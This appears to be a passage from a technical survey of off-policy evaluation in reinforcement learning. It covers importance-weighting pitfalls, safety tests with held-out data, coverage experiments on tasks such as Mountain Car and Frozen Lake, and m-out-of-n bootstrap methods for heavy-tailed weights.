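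The average weight, which should be close to 1, reveals both problems. Swaminathan and Joachims trained policies on four labelling tasks with a method that already penalized high variance. When all losses were negative (equivalent to positive rewards), the learned policies had average weights between 1.2 and 5.4. When all losses were positive, the average weights were between 0.000 and 0.27. On the task with an average of 0.000, the learned policy got 17.3 of 22 labels wrong, compared with 3.4 for the behaviour policy. The variance penalty did not prevent this because a policy that gives the logged actions little probability also has a low estimated variance.

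They recommend learning with the self-normalized estimator, which *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) describes as a standard tool. With it, a policy can no longer raise its estimate by scaling all its weights up or down by the same factor. In the same experiments, the average weights were between 0.82 and 0.98.

Self-normalization still lets a policy avoid part of the data. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, give the example of a hospital where some patients arrive much sicker than others. If a policy avoids every treatment that the sickest patients received, those patients have zero weight and the estimate averages only over the healthier ones, but a real policy cannot choose its patients. Rescaling returns to be non-negative removes the incentive to avoid the sickest patients' treatments for ordinary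 importance sampling, but not for the self-normalized estimator. Liu and colleagues instead restrict the policy to actions that the data contain for similar states.

### Choosing the worse of two policies

Skewed weights can make a comparison between policies misleading even if nobody optimizes anything. Ordinary importance sampling is unbiased for each policy, but the comparison depends on which estimate is usually higher, and an estimate with a heavy right tail is usually below its mean.

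Doroudi and colleagues show that importance sampling can favour the worse of two policies. Their example is a chain of ten states with trajectories of 200 steps. Moving left earns 1 and returns the agent to the start. Moving right earns nothing until the last state, where it earns 10 each time. The behaviour policy chooses each direction half the time. One candidate policy moves left 99% of the time and earns about 200, and the other moves right 99% of the time and earns about 1,700. The two candidates' importance weights have the same distribution. With 1,000 trajectories, the ordinary estimate was higher for the worse policy about 60% of the time, and the self-normalized estimate about 95% of the time. This happens because the behaviour policy rarely moves right enough times in a row to reach the large rewards, but it earns the small ones constantly.

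The estimators can also favour policies that produce short trajectories, as in the earlier task with two chains. Doroudi and colleagues point out that this matters for teaching software and dialogue systems, because a bad policy may make users leave early.

Choosing the worse candidate is not necessarily unsafe. The safety test should pass it if it still beats the baseline, and a correct bound will reject it if it does not. But the user may discard the better policy without testing it.

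### One candidate, one test

The safety test of Thomas and colleagues avoids multiple comparisons because it tests only one candidate policy, on data that the search did not use. They put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set, which the algorithm can use without limit to search for a candidate, and the rest in a test set.

For each policy, the search uses the training data to predict the bound that the larger test set would give. For BCa, it draws resamples of the test set's size from the training data. Among the policies predicted to pass, it chooses the one with the highest self-normalized estimate. If none is predicted to pass, it chooses the one with the highest predicted bound.

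With little data, this search tends to find policies that look excellent in training but fail the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore limit how far the candidate can move from the initial policy, and choose the limit by cross-validation. For example, if the limit is 50% and the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time, the candidate's probability must be between 20% and 70%. On the Mountain Car task with the concentration inequality, limiting the candidate reduced the data needed for an improvement from 900 trajectories to 400.

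Splitting works because the candidate depends only on the training set. Once the training set is given, the candidate is fixed, and the test trajectories are new draws from the behaviour policy. Write e(π) for the bound's error rate when the analyst fixes policy π in advance. The error rate after a search is then

E[e(π_c)], averaged over the candidates π_c that the search proposes

A concentration inequality guarantees that e(π) is at most δ for every policy, so the average of e(π) is also at most δ. A bootstrap bound doesn't guarantee that limit for every policy, and the search influences which policies enter the average.

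Splitting the data removes the error due to selection but not the error due to the tail of the held-out weights. In the example with 1,000 actions, 40 of the 200 trajectories go to training and 160 to the test. If every action returns +1, splitting reduces the error rate of the percentile bound from 68% to 0.06%. If every action returns −1, an analyst who uses all the data for both training and testing can always find an action with a bound of zero, above the true value of −1, so the error rate is 100%. Splitting only reduces it to 85%, because the candidate's action is missing from 85% of test sets.

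Liu and colleagues conclude that splitting the data is generally insufficient, since a policy that avoids the sickest patients in training is likely to avoid them in the held-out data too. Suppose half the patients are sick and have a return of 0 whatever the treatment, while the others have a return of 1. Doctors give sick patients an alternative treatment 0.2% of the time. A policy that always gives sick patients the alternative, and otherwise copies the doctors, has a true performance of 0.5. In 96% of training sets of 40 patients, no sick patient received the alternative, so the self-normalized estimate is 1 and the search ranks this policy above the doctors' own. In 85% of test sets of 160 patients, again no sick patient received it, and the lower bound is 1. So e(π) is 85% for the chosen policy, even though the test data are independent of the search. The average weight would be a warning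 sign, since it would be about 0.5 when its expected value is 1.

A held-out set can at least show how much the chosen policy's estimate depended on selection. Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, built 500 models for setting hospital ventilators and selected the one with the highest bootstrap lower bound. Its estimated return was 93.64 on the validation data and 91.98 on a separate test set from the same database, a fairly small drop. On data from other hospitals, it was 84.1. All three estimates come from patients treated by clinicians, so agreement between them can't rule out a bad outcome that appears in none of the data sets.

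### Testing again with the same data

Thomas and colleagues also propose an incremental algorithm, Daedalus. It repeatedly deploys the approved policy with the highest estimate, collects new trajectories, divides them between training and test sets, and tests a new candidate. When it approves a candidate, it discards the test set and starts a new one.

The guarantee applies to each round separately. Over k rounds, the chance of approving at least one bad policy can reach kδ. The paper prints the limit as 2δ for any k, but extending its argument for two policies to k rounds gives kδ. With ten independent tests at 5%, the chance of at least one error can be 40%.

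A variant, Daedalus2, keeps the test set after approving a policy. The old test trajectories helped decide which policy collected the next data, and those data help choose the next candidate. The algorithm then tests that candidate partly on the old trajectories, so the importance-weighted returns may be biased. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the effect to be small compared with the benefit of a growing test set. With the concentration inequality, the guarantee still holds until the policy first changes, because the initial policy collected all the data up to then.

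Their experiments support this judgement only in part. The share of wrong approvals was below 0.6% on Mountain Car and zero on the other two tasks, but one of those two had only ten trials. An approval counts as wrong only if the policy is worse than the baseline, so a search that mostly finds real improvements will make few errors even if its bounds are often too high. Heavy tails make reusing the test set riskier, because one trajectory with a large weight and a good outcome can help a series of similar candidates pass.

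Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, avoid reusing data by requesting 300 new trajectories in each of up to ten rounds, 20 for training and 280 for testing. New data remove the dependence between the policy and the test data, but errors still accumulate over rounds unless each test uses a smaller δ. In their Mountain Car experiments, the bootstrap bound with self-normalized importance sampling never detected that a learned policy outperformed the behaviour policy, although two of the three learning methods produced better policies.

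### Bounds that allow for the search

Recent methods try to avoid splitting the data. Chernozhukov and colleagues compute a lower bound for every policy, using a multiplier large enough for all the bounds to hold at once, and choose the policy with the highest bound. Because all the bounds hold, the chosen policy's bound does too. In one application, the social programme with the highest estimated benefit per dollar had an estimate of 1.39 and a standard error of 1.11. Their method put 97% of the budget into another programme, with an estimate of 1.16 and a standard error of 0.04. This raised the lower bound from −2.14 to 1.04.

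The method requires the largest standardized error to have about the same distribution as it would if the estimates were normal. With importance weights, choosing the highest bound can favour a policy whose standard error is small only because its extreme weights are missing from the sample. Even for bounded data, the theory only limits the approximation error to order (ln⁵(pn)/n)^(1/4) for p policies and n trajectories. Ignoring the unknown constant, this is above 3 for 1,000 policies and 10,000 trajectories, so the theory gives no guarantee at that size.

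Wei (2025), in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness*, adapts simultaneous intervals to off-policy evaluation and develops a sequential alternative. The sequential method learns a policy from the first participants, evaluates it on later ones, and keeps updating it, so each participant's data are used to evaluate only policies learned from earlier participants. In data from 349 users of an alcohol-reduction app, the estimated improvement over random notifications was 0.095, with a lower bound of 0.035. This bound applies to an average over the successive policies, and therefore to the best possible policy, but not necessarily to the last one learned. Both methods assume finite variance and a normal limit.

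Replacing the weights with a predictive model does not solve the selection problem either. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no policy could beat random assignment, but model-based evaluation reported gains of about 60%. They prove that such errors can occur even when the model that chooses the policy and the model that evaluates it are trained on separate data, because both can have the same bias. They consider held-out importance weighting valid for randomized data but warn that its variance can be very high.

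Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, account for variance when choosing which policy to test. They weigh a policy's expected improvement against its expected z-score in the held-out test, which is the improvement divided by its standard error. The policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to the behaviour policy and makes a small improvement that the test can confirm. The calculation uses known action probabilities and predicted outcomes, so it takes extreme weights into account even if they never occurred in the data.

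Their analysis covers single decisions, but staying close to the behaviour policy matters even more over long horizons. If the target policy in the 50-step example took the first action 55% of the time instead of 90%, the second moment of its weights would fall from 55 billion to 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.6.

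## What have coverage experiments in off-policy evaluation found?

In theory, a bootstrap lower bound can be much too cautious or much too optimistic. Experiments can show which happens on a particular task, but they need a simulator. The researcher first runs the target policy in the simulator many times to find its true performance V (Hanna and colleagues used a million runs), then counts how many bounds from simulated data sets exceed V. Researchers can't do this with real records because they don't know V. For example, Radi (2022), in *A Framework for Safe Evaluation of Offline Learning*, computed bounds from the records of sepsis patients but had no true value to compare them with.

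Most of the experiments on lower bounds report error rates near or below 5%. However, they mostly evaluate policies at least as good as the behaviour policy, which is the safer case for a lower bound. Two studies of two-sided intervals based on importance weights found much worse coverage.

### A simulation without a policy

In the most precise of these experiments, which involves no policy, Thomas and colleagues drew samples of 20 to 2,000 observations from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which has a mean of 100. They computed a 95% lower bound on the mean with each of their three methods. They repeated this 100,000 times, so the standard error of a measured 5% error rate is 0.07 percentage points.

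BCa's failure rate stayed close to 5% at every sample size. The failure rate of Student's t-test started well below 5% and approached it as the samples grew, as the skewness formula predicts (1.5% with 20 observations and 4.7% with 2,000). The concentration inequality never failed.

But a gamma distribution has a light tail. In a typical sample of 2,000, the largest observation is about five times the mean and makes up 0.25% of the total. In a typical sample from the 50-step example, the largest weight made up 68% of the total, even with 10,000 trajectories. The simulation shows that BCa corrects well for mild skewness, but not how well it works when a few weights dominate the sample.

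### Lower bounds on Mountain Car

Three groups of experiments use the Mountain Car task. All three hold each action for several updates so that there are fewer decisions and the importance weights vary less.

Thomas and colleagues ran their incremental algorithm, Daedalus2, 100 times each on Mountain Car and a small gridworld with at most ten steps, and ten times on a digital marketing task built from company data. With BCa, the algorithm could find improvements from as few as 50 trajectories.

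The low rates of wrong approvals mentioned earlier are weaker evidence than they look. The rate on Mountain Car was above zero but below 0.6%. One error in 100 runs would be 1%, so this rate presumably counts all the safety tests within the runs, and those tests are not independent because Daedalus2 reuses its test data. On the marketing task, ten runs without an error are compatible with a true error rate as high as 26% per run. A bound can also be wrong without causing a wrong approval.

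Hanna and colleagues measured the error rate of the bounds on two tasks, Mountain Car and CliffWorld. They generated 400 data sets at each sample size for Mountain Car and 100 for CliffWorld, and used 2,000 resamples for every bound. Their version of Mountain Car has a horizon of 100 steps. The behaviour policy chooses uniformly among three actions, and the target policy reaches the goal in about 35 steps. In CliffWorld, a point mass must steer around cliffs to reach a goal. Both policies add Gaussian noise to the same hand-written controller, and the behaviour policy's noise has the larger variance.

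On Mountain Car, the error rates of the model-based and weighted doubly robust bounds were well below 5%, although they could exceed 5% with only two trajectories. The bounds were still fairly tight because both estimators have low variance. On CliffWorld, Hanna and colleagues report error rates of about 5%, the allowed rate.

Their plots of average bounds need more care, because they average only the valid ones, those at or below V. They did this so that bounds above V would not make an unsafe method look tight. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose that a bound varies normally between data sets, with standard deviation s:

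| Centre of the bound's distribution | Error rate | Average of all bounds | Average of valid bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645s below V | 5% | 1.645s below V | 1.75s below V |
| V | 50% | V | 0.80s below V |

A bound that is wrong half the time looks about twice as tight as a correct one. The average of valid bounds is also below V for every method, even an unsafe one, so the plot is of little use without the error rates.

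The 2021 paper by Radi and colleagues compared average bounds with the true performance of policies that were still being learned. Radi's thesis adds error rates for the Mountain Car experiments, from 40 runs with each of three learning methods. The bounds used self-normalized importance sampling, a model, or the weighted doubly robust estimator. Radi reports that the rates were within the allowed 5%, except in two instances that slightly exceeded it, and suggests more data would fix these.

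With 40 runs, the lowest possible observed error rate above 5% is 7.5%, or three errors. If the true error rate were 5%, three or more errors would occur 32% of the time. The experiment produced 90 error rates, from three learning methods, three estimators and ten rounds, so about 29 would be expected to exceed 5% if every true rate were 5%. Only two did, which suggests that most of the true rates were well below 5%.

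The importance sampling bounds were this safe because they were very loose. The table shows the average difference between the bound and the policy's true performance on Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1.

| Learning method | Self-normalized importance sampling | Model | Weighted doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (imitates the data) | 28.7 | 22.7 | 17.6 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 43.7 | 13.6 | 12.8 |
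| Double DQN | 49.0 | 7.9 | 6.2 |

Of the three methods, behaviour cloning stays closest to the behaviour policy, and its importance sampling bound was the least loose. The other two methods moved further from the data, which helps explain why importance sampling never detected that their policies were better. A similar pattern appeared on Pendulum, a task with continuous actions and 50 steps, but the thesis gives error rates only for Mountain Car.

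These results also fit the earlier point that, with little data, self-normalization makes the bound cautious if the target policy is better than the behaviour policy. Hanna and colleagues compared a policy that solves Mountain Car with a random one, and Radi's learning methods produced policies about as good as the behaviour policy or better. We can't infer from the low error rates in these experiments what would happen with a learned policy that takes a rare, harmful action.

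### Frozen Lake

Kostrikov and Nachum found much worse results for importance sampling in Frozen Lake, a grid where an agent tries to reach a goal but sometimes moves in an unintended direction. The target policy is near-optimal. The behaviour policy copies it but takes a random action 20% of the time, which lowers performance from about 0.0007 to 0.0002 on their scale. For each sample size, they generated 200 data sets and counted how often a two-sided interval contained the true performance.

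Coverage experiments in off-policy evaluation have compared importance sampling intervals built with the bootstrap, Student's t and two concentration inequalities, along with bootstrap intervals from a doubly robust estimator. Most of these methods had coverage far below or far above the nominal level.

The direct method, which evaluates the policy in a model of the environment, did better. Its bootstrap coverage approached the nominal level as the data grew, but was far too low with fewer than 50 episodes. To correct this, Kostrikov and Nachum added two copies of every transition to the data, one with a higher reward and one with a lower. Changing the reward by a quarter of its standard deviation brought coverage slightly above the nominal level, even in small samples.

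The horizon makes the weights in this experiment extreme, even though the policies look similar. Suppose the target policy is deterministic and there are four actions. The behaviour policy then takes the target policy's action 85% of the time. Over 50 steps, it matches the target policy at every step in only 0.03% of trajectories. Those trajectories have a weight of about 3,400, and all the others have a weight of zero. This is similar to the earlier example of an action with a weight of 1,000.

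The Frozen Lake results seem to contradict Hanna and colleagues, who recommend bootstrapped importance sampling as the safest approximate method when a good model is not available. But two-sided coverage can hide which end fails, and the example with the weight of 1,000 shows how much this matters. With 200 trajectories and the percentile bootstrap, the results are:

| Return of the rare action | Coverage of the two-sided 90% interval | Error rate of the 95% lower bound |
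|---|---|---|
| +1 | 18% | 0.1% |
| −1 | 18% | 82% |

Two intervals can have the same very low coverage even when one's lower bound is almost always correct and the other's is usually wrong. In Frozen Lake, returns cannot be negative, so missing a rare success lowers the estimate. Where importance sampling intervals had too little coverage, most of the failures may therefore have come from upper ends that were too low. The published coverage rates combine failures at both ends, so they cannot confirm this.

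Kostrikov and Nachum also tested three simulated robot tasks with continuous actions. Each result comes from only five random seeds, so a single failure changes the measured coverage by 20 percentage points. Five seeds are enough to detect intervals that are wildly wrong, as some of the importance sampling intervals were, but not to distinguish a 5% error rate from 20%, because all five intervals would be correct about a third of the time even with a 20% error rate.

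### Longer horizons and more distant policies

If extreme weights cause poor coverage, coverage should get worse as the horizon grows and the two policies move apart. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, varied both in an inventory control task, where an agent repeatedly decides how many items to order before it knows the demand. Each policy orders a random number of items with some probability and otherwise follows the optimal rule. That probability is 0.4 for the behaviour policy and between 0.15 and 0.65 for the target policy. The horizon is 20 or 40 steps.

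Foffano and colleagues mainly study conformal prediction, which builds prediction intervals without assuming a particular distribution, but they include a bootstrap based on importance weights for comparison. They averaged results over 30 runs, each with 2,000 starting states. When the two policies were almost the same, the bootstrap intervals had about the nominal 90% coverage. As the policies moved apart, the intervals became too short and were centred in the wrong place. Coverage fell at both horizons, and very rapidly at 40 steps.

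The importance weights in this experiment varied less than those in the earlier examples. At either end of the range of target policies, the one-step ratio has a second moment of about 1.22, so the weight for a whole trajectory has a second moment of about 56 over 20 steps and 3,200 over 40. In the two-action example, the second moment was 20,000 at 20 steps.

However, the intervals are meant to contain the return of a single new trajectory, which can be far from the average return, V. The method also uses the bootstrap in an unusual way, taking the midpoint of a bootstrap interval for each of the two quantiles it needs. A safety test would use each interval's outer limit, which leaves a margin for estimation error that the midpoint does not. The experiment is therefore good evidence that weighted estimates get worse as the horizon grows, but only indirect evidence about bootstrap lower bounds.

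### Resampling episodes, transitions or a model

Some experiments compare ways of resampling for estimators that don't use trajectory weights. Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, studied an estimator that fits the expected future reward for each state and action, working backwards from the last step. In a small Cliff Walking task, they compared the true distribution of the estimation error with two bootstrap distributions, using 10,000 draws for each. Resampling whole episodes reproduced the true distribution closely, while resampling single transitions gave an irregular and incorrect one. The behaviour and target policies were identical, so this comparison isolates the effect of dependence within episodes and does not test poor overlap.

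Wang and colleagues later published coverage rates for both kinds of resampling and for a third method, which estimates a model of the environment and generates new trajectories from it. They used a closely related estimator without trajectory weights and tested it on two tasks. The first has two states, two actions and ten steps. The second is a version of Cliff Walking in which the agent's moves are partly random. The penalty is 1 for each step and 50 for a fall, and episodes vary in length. The target policy is near-optimal, and the behaviour policy adds a small amount of random exploration.

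On the ten-step task, coverage of the two-sided 95% intervals was between 89% and 97% for all three methods. Cliff Walking was much harder with few trajectories. The table gives the coverage and average width of the 95% intervals when the policies differ.

| Trajectories | Resampling episodes | Resampling transitions | Generating from a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93%, width 944 | 99%, width 2,370 | 72%, width 687 |
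| 100 | 99%, width 67 | 100%, width 264 | 86%, width 96 |
| 200 | 94%, width 5.6 | 90%, width 5.5 | 88%, width 5.6 |
| 500 | 93%, width 3.5 | 95%, width 3.5 | 95%, width 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 94%, width 2.5 | 95%, width 2.5 | 94%, width 2.5 |

Wang and colleagues describe the model-based method's shorter intervals as an efficiency advantage, but acknowledge that its coverage can be too low. With 50 trajectories, the low coverage matters more, because the method's nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 28% of the time. With 100 trajectories, its intervals were on average wider than those from resampling episodes and also had lower coverage.

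Average width is a poor measure when a few intervals are enormous. With 100 trajectories, lowering the nominal level from 95% to 90% reduced the average width of the model-based intervals from 96 to 12. A few resampled data sets probably produced models in which the agent almost never finishes, so its estimated performance was extremely low.

If so, most of the extra width would be above the estimate and would not make a lower bound more reliable. These intervals use the basic method, so resampled values far below the estimate raise the upper limit without changing the lower limit. An interval 944 wide could still have a lower limit close to the estimate. The tables give only the coverage of the whole interval, so the error rate of the lower limit is unknown.

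Transition resampling also did better here than Hao and colleagues' results might suggest. In small samples its intervals were extremely wide but usually contained the true value, and with 500 or more trajectories they were about the same as those from resampling episodes. This does not make transition resampling safe in general, because the dependence within an episode varies by task.

### How precise are the error rates?

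If a bound's true error rate is p, the rate measured in m independent data sets has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). For p = 5% and 100 data sets, this is 2.2 percentage points. A bound that fails 8% of the time would show five or fewer failures in 18% of experiments of 100 data sets. Measuring a 5% error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, would require about 1,800 data sets.

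Wang and colleagues used 100 data sets in each experiment, enough to show clearly that the model-based coverage of 72% is too low, but too few to reliably distinguish 93% from 95%. They also drew only 100 resamples for each interval, so the limits of a 95% interval depend on the two or three most extreme resampled values at each end.

With enough repetitions, a simulation can measure the error rate accurately even when the importance weights have infinite variance. Heavy tails do not make this harder, because each data set counts only as a success or a failure.

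| Study | Task and horizon | Bootstrapped estimator | Data sets or runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Gamma distribution, no policy | Sample mean | 100,000 | BCa lower bound wrong about 5% of the time |
| Thomas and colleagues | Gridworld (10 steps), Mountain Car, digital marketing | Importance sampling | 100, 100 and 10 | Wrong approvals: none, below 0.6%, none |
| Hanna and colleagues | Mountain Car (100 steps) | Model, weighted doubly robust | 400 | Lower bounds wrong well under 5% of the time, except with two trajectories |
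| Hanna and colleagues | CliffWorld | Model, weighted doubly robust | 100 | Lower bounds wrong about 5% of the time |
| Kostrikov and Nachum | Frozen Lake | Importance sampling, doubly robust, direct method | 200 | Two-sided coverage mostly far from nominal for the first two, near nominal for the third with enough data |
| Radi | Mountain Car | Self-normalized importance sampling, model, weighted doubly robust | 40 | Lower bounds slightly above 5% in two instances |
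| Foffano and colleagues | Inventory control (20 and 40 steps) | Weighted quantiles of the return | 30 | Two-sided coverage falls as the policies diverge, fastest at 40 steps |
| Wang and colleagues | Two-state task (10 steps) | Estimator without trajectory weights | 100 | Two-sided 95% intervals cover 89–97% |
| Wang and colleagues | Cliff Walking (variable length) | Estimator without trajectory weights | 100 | Two-sided 95% intervals cover 72–100% |

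### Untested combinations of tail and horizon

None of the experiments in the table was designed to test importance weights with infinite variance. Where the papers describe both policies, one can calculate an upper bound on the one-step ratio. This bound is 3 in the Mountain Car task of Hanna and colleagues, because the behaviour policy chooses uniformly among three actions. It is 1.25 in Frozen Lake and about 1.6 in inventory control. The ratio is also bounded on CliffWorld, because the behaviour policy has the larger variance. With a finite horizon, the trajectory weights in these tasks are therefore bounded.

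Bounded weights can still be extreme over 50 or 100 steps, so the Mountain Car and Frozen Lake experiments test samples that a few trajectories may dominate. But they do not separate the effects of the tail and the horizon. No experiment at any horizon, including a single decision, has a known tail index α below 2, where the ordinary bootstrap is inconsistent, or between 2 and 3, where the variance is finite but the skewness is not. Only Foffano and colleagues varied the horizon with the task and policies fixed, and their intervals were for single returns.

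A researcher could use the earlier Gaussian example to test the two effects separately, because the ratio of the policies' variances sets α and adding independent steps does not change α. The experiment could run several values of α with 1, 10 and 50 steps, once with the largest weights on good outcomes and once with them on bad ones. The second case matters most for safety, but existing experiments on lower bounds mostly leave it out.

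## Do smaller resamples restore coverage?

When the variance is infinite, the ordinary bootstrap fails because a resample as large as the data set repeats or omits the few largest observations. The standard fix is to draw much smaller resamples. In theory this restores the right error rate for any tail index α above 1, but convergence is slow and the bound can depend heavily on the resample size.

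### Drawing m trajectories instead of n

Let m be the resample size and V̂ the estimate from all n trajectories. The m-out-of-n bootstrap draws m trajectories with replacement and subsampling draws them without replacement, but the two methods otherwise compute a lower bound in the same way.

1. Draw m of the n importance-weighted returns and compute their average, V̂ₘ.
2. Repeat many times, and find the (1−δ)-quantile of the differences V̂ₘ − V̂. Call it q.
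3. Multiply q by (m/n)^(1−1/α), because an average of n returns varies less than an average of m.
4. Subtract the result from V̂.

With smaller resamples, the basic bootstrap bound needs an extra rescaling step, which requires the tail index α. The step multiplies the margin by (m/n)^(1 − 1/α), where m is the resample size and n is the number of trajectories. With finite variance, the exponent is ½. If α is between 1 and 2, the error of an average shrinks more slowly, like n^(1/α − 1), so the exponent is smaller and the margin has to be larger. For 10,000 trajectories and resamples of 100, the factor is 0.10 with finite variance, 0.22 at α = 1.5 and 0.46 at α = 1.2. An analyst who wrongly assumes finite variance when α is 1.5 therefore subtracts less than half of the necessary margin.

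Romano and Wolf (1999), in *Subsampling inference for the mean in the heavy-tailed case*, show that an estimate of α is good enough if its error shrinks faster than 1/ln n. This is a weak requirement in theory, but in the same example, mistaking an α of 1.5 for 1.76 makes the margin 37% too small. Romano and Wolf estimate α by measuring how quickly the spread of the resampled averages shrinks as m grows. They also propose subsampling the t-statistic, which doesn't require an estimate of α.

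In *moonboot*, a paper on their software for these methods, Dalitz and Lögler (2025) tested a similar way of estimating the exponent. For a rank correlation whose true exponent is 0.5, estimates from 100 observations averaged 0.18 with one range of resample sizes and 0.49 with another. They recommend finding the exponent another way.

### Why small resamples work

Suppose the weights follow the earlier distribution, P(W > t) = (3t)^(−1.5), and we draw resamples of size 1,000 from a million trajectories. On average, one weight in 1,000 exceeds 33, so the data set contains about 1,000 such weights. Each resample includes about one of them, usually a different one each time. The largest weight in a resample therefore varies much as it would between new samples of 1,000. The largest weight in the whole data set, typically around 4,000, appears in only about 0.1% of resamples.

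By contrast, the extremes in a resample of a million come from the few largest weights in the data, and 37% of such resamples omit the largest weight.

The resampled averages still centre on V̂ instead of the true performance V. But at α = 1.5, the error of V̂ is about ten times smaller than that of an average of 1,000 returns, and it becomes relatively smaller still as m/n shrinks. The method therefore needs m to grow, so that averages of m returns approach the stable law, and m/n to go to zero, so that the extremes in the data don't determine the result.

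Romano and Wolf summarize the theorems for the heavy-tailed mean. Athreya proved in 1985 that, with the right scaling, the m-out-of-n bootstrap distribution converges in probability to the correct limit if m goes to infinity and m/n goes to zero. Arcones and Giné (1989), in *The bootstrap of the mean with arbitrary bootstrap sample size*, strengthened this to almost sure convergence if m·ln(ln n)/n also goes to zero. This condition is only slightly stricter, since ln(ln n) is below 3 even for 100 million trajectories. Neither result applies when the scaling is estimated, and neither provides a way to choose m.

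Politis and Romano (1994), in *Large Sample Confidence Regions Based on Subsamples under Minimal Assumptions*, proved a much more general theorem for subsampling, which requires little more than that the estimate, suitably scaled, has a limit distribution. Each subsample is a sample of size m from the true distribution, whereas drawing with replacement can repeat observations. Bickel, Götze and van Zwet (1997), in *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations*, show that drawing with replacement also works if about √m repeats do not change the statistic much. For a mean, repeats matter little when m is small. For example, a resample of 100 from 10,000 trajectories contains about half a repeated pair on average.

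### The price in data

Consistency does not determine how much data the method needs. Hall and Jing (1998), in *Comparison of Bootstrap and Asymptotic Approximations*, found that in an important class of heavy-tailed problems, smaller resamples approximate the distribution less accurately than asymptotic methods, even with the best possible resample size m.

A rough calculation shows where the inaccuracy comes from. The first error arises because the resampled averages centre on V̂. Relative to their spread, the error of V̂ is of order (m/n)^((α−1)/α), which favours a small m. The second arises because an average of m returns does not yet follow the stable law. That law describes the contribution of the extremes and leaves out the ordinary variation of the moderate values. If the tail is close to an exact power law, this error is of order m^(−(2−α)/α), which favours a large m. The two errors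 are equal when m = n^(α−1), and the total is then of order

n^(−(α−1)(2−α)/α)

When the tail index α is 1.5, the best resample size m is about √n and the error shrinks like n^(−1/6). Halving the error therefore takes 64 times as much data, for example 640,000 trajectories instead of 10,000. The table compares this approach with using the stable law directly when all its parameters are known.

| α | Best m | Data needed to halve the error, smaller resamples | Data needed to halve the error, known stable law |
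|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | n^0.2 | 180 times | 2.8 times |
| 1.5 | n^0.5 | 64 times | 8 times |
| 1.8 | n^0.8 | 2,400 times | 510 times |

No value of α gives a much better rate than α = 1.5. The comparison favors the stable law, however, because it treats the law's tail index, skewness and scale as known, and an analyst would have to estimate them. *A Parametric Bootstrap for Heavy Tailed Distributions* (Cornea and Davidson, 2012) also describes Hall and Jing's result as a comparison with tests for which these parameters are given.

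When the extreme returns are positive, the first error makes a lower bound too high. If V̂ is too high, the differences V̂ₘ − V̂ are too low, and so is the margin. The margin is too small by a factor of 1 + r, where r is the rescaling factor, and this raises the error rate from δ to roughly δ(1 + r)^α. With 10,000 trajectories, resamples of 100 and α = 1.5, a nominal 5% error rate rises to between 6% and 7%. The second error can add to this or offset it. Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2011) warn that confidence sets from much smaller resamples can instead be very conservative.

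Bickel and colleagues, drawing on an earlier version of Hall and Jing's work, call the m-out-of-n bootstrap a "very poor estimate" in the stable-law case, even though it is consistent. For other problems, they propose computing the bootstrap at two small sizes and extrapolating to n, but they do not expect this to help here. Hall and Jing combine small resamples with the stable law, which does better than either alone in some circumstances. Bickel and colleagues object that nobody can check from the data whether the conditions for this improvement hold.

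Smaller resamples also reduce accuracy when the ordinary bootstrap would have worked. Arcones (2003) proved in *On the Asymptotic Accuracy of the Bootstrap under Arbitrary Resampling Size* that if the fourth moment is finite, the best m for an average is of the same order as n. With a much smaller m, the error is of order 1/√m instead of 1/√n, which is 0.1 instead of 0.01 for resamples of 100 from 10,000 trajectories. In Dalitz and Lögler's simulations with the mean of a bounded distribution, smaller resamples were competitive with the ordinary bootstrap only above about 2,000 observations, and only with a lucky choice of m. An analyst who uses smaller resamples because α might be below 2 therefore loses accuracy even if α is above 2.

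### How large should m be?

The theorems allow m to be √n, n^0.9 or anything else that grows more slowly than n. With a single data set, these choices can give very different bounds.

The earlier example with a weight of 1,000 shows how different. The target policy always takes an action that the behaviour policy takes once in 1,000 decisions, and there are 200 trajectories. The variance is finite, so the rescaling factor is √(m/n). The error rates of the 95% lower bound from subsampling are:

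| Subsample size m | Return +1 | Return −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 82% |
| 14 | below 0.01% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 82% |

Suppose that the return is +1 and the data contain the rare action once, so the estimate is 5. With m = 5, only 2.5% of subsamples include that trajectory, so the 95% quantile of their averages is 0. The 95% quantile of their differences from the estimate is then −5. This makes the margin negative, and subtracting it raises the bound to 5.8, above both the estimate and the true performance of 1. With m = 14, 7% of subsamples include the trajectory, and the bound falls to −12.6.

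If the return is −1, the choice of m makes no difference, because every subsample of zeros has an average of zero.

A large m causes a different problem. Subsamples drawn without replacement overlap more as m grows, so the spread of their averages is too small. When the variance is finite, this spread is about 13% too small at m = n/4, and at m = n the bound equals the estimate.

*On the Choice of m in the m out of n Bootstrap* (Bickel and Sakov, 2008) studies a rule that picks m from the data. As Dalitz and Lögler describe it, the analyst tries a sequence of sizes, each 75% of the one before, such as 10,000, 7,500, 5,625, 4,219 and so on for 10,000 trajectories. The analyst computes the distribution of the rescaled differences at each size, then measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution functions for each pair of neighbouring sizes. The rule selects the size at which this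 gap is smallest, because sizes that already give nearly the correct limit should have nearly the same distribution. Bickel and Sakov give conditions under which the resulting bounds are asymptotically valid.

Romano and Wolf use a similar idea but choose the m around which the confidence limits themselves change least. They call the method heuristic and do not claim that it is optimal.

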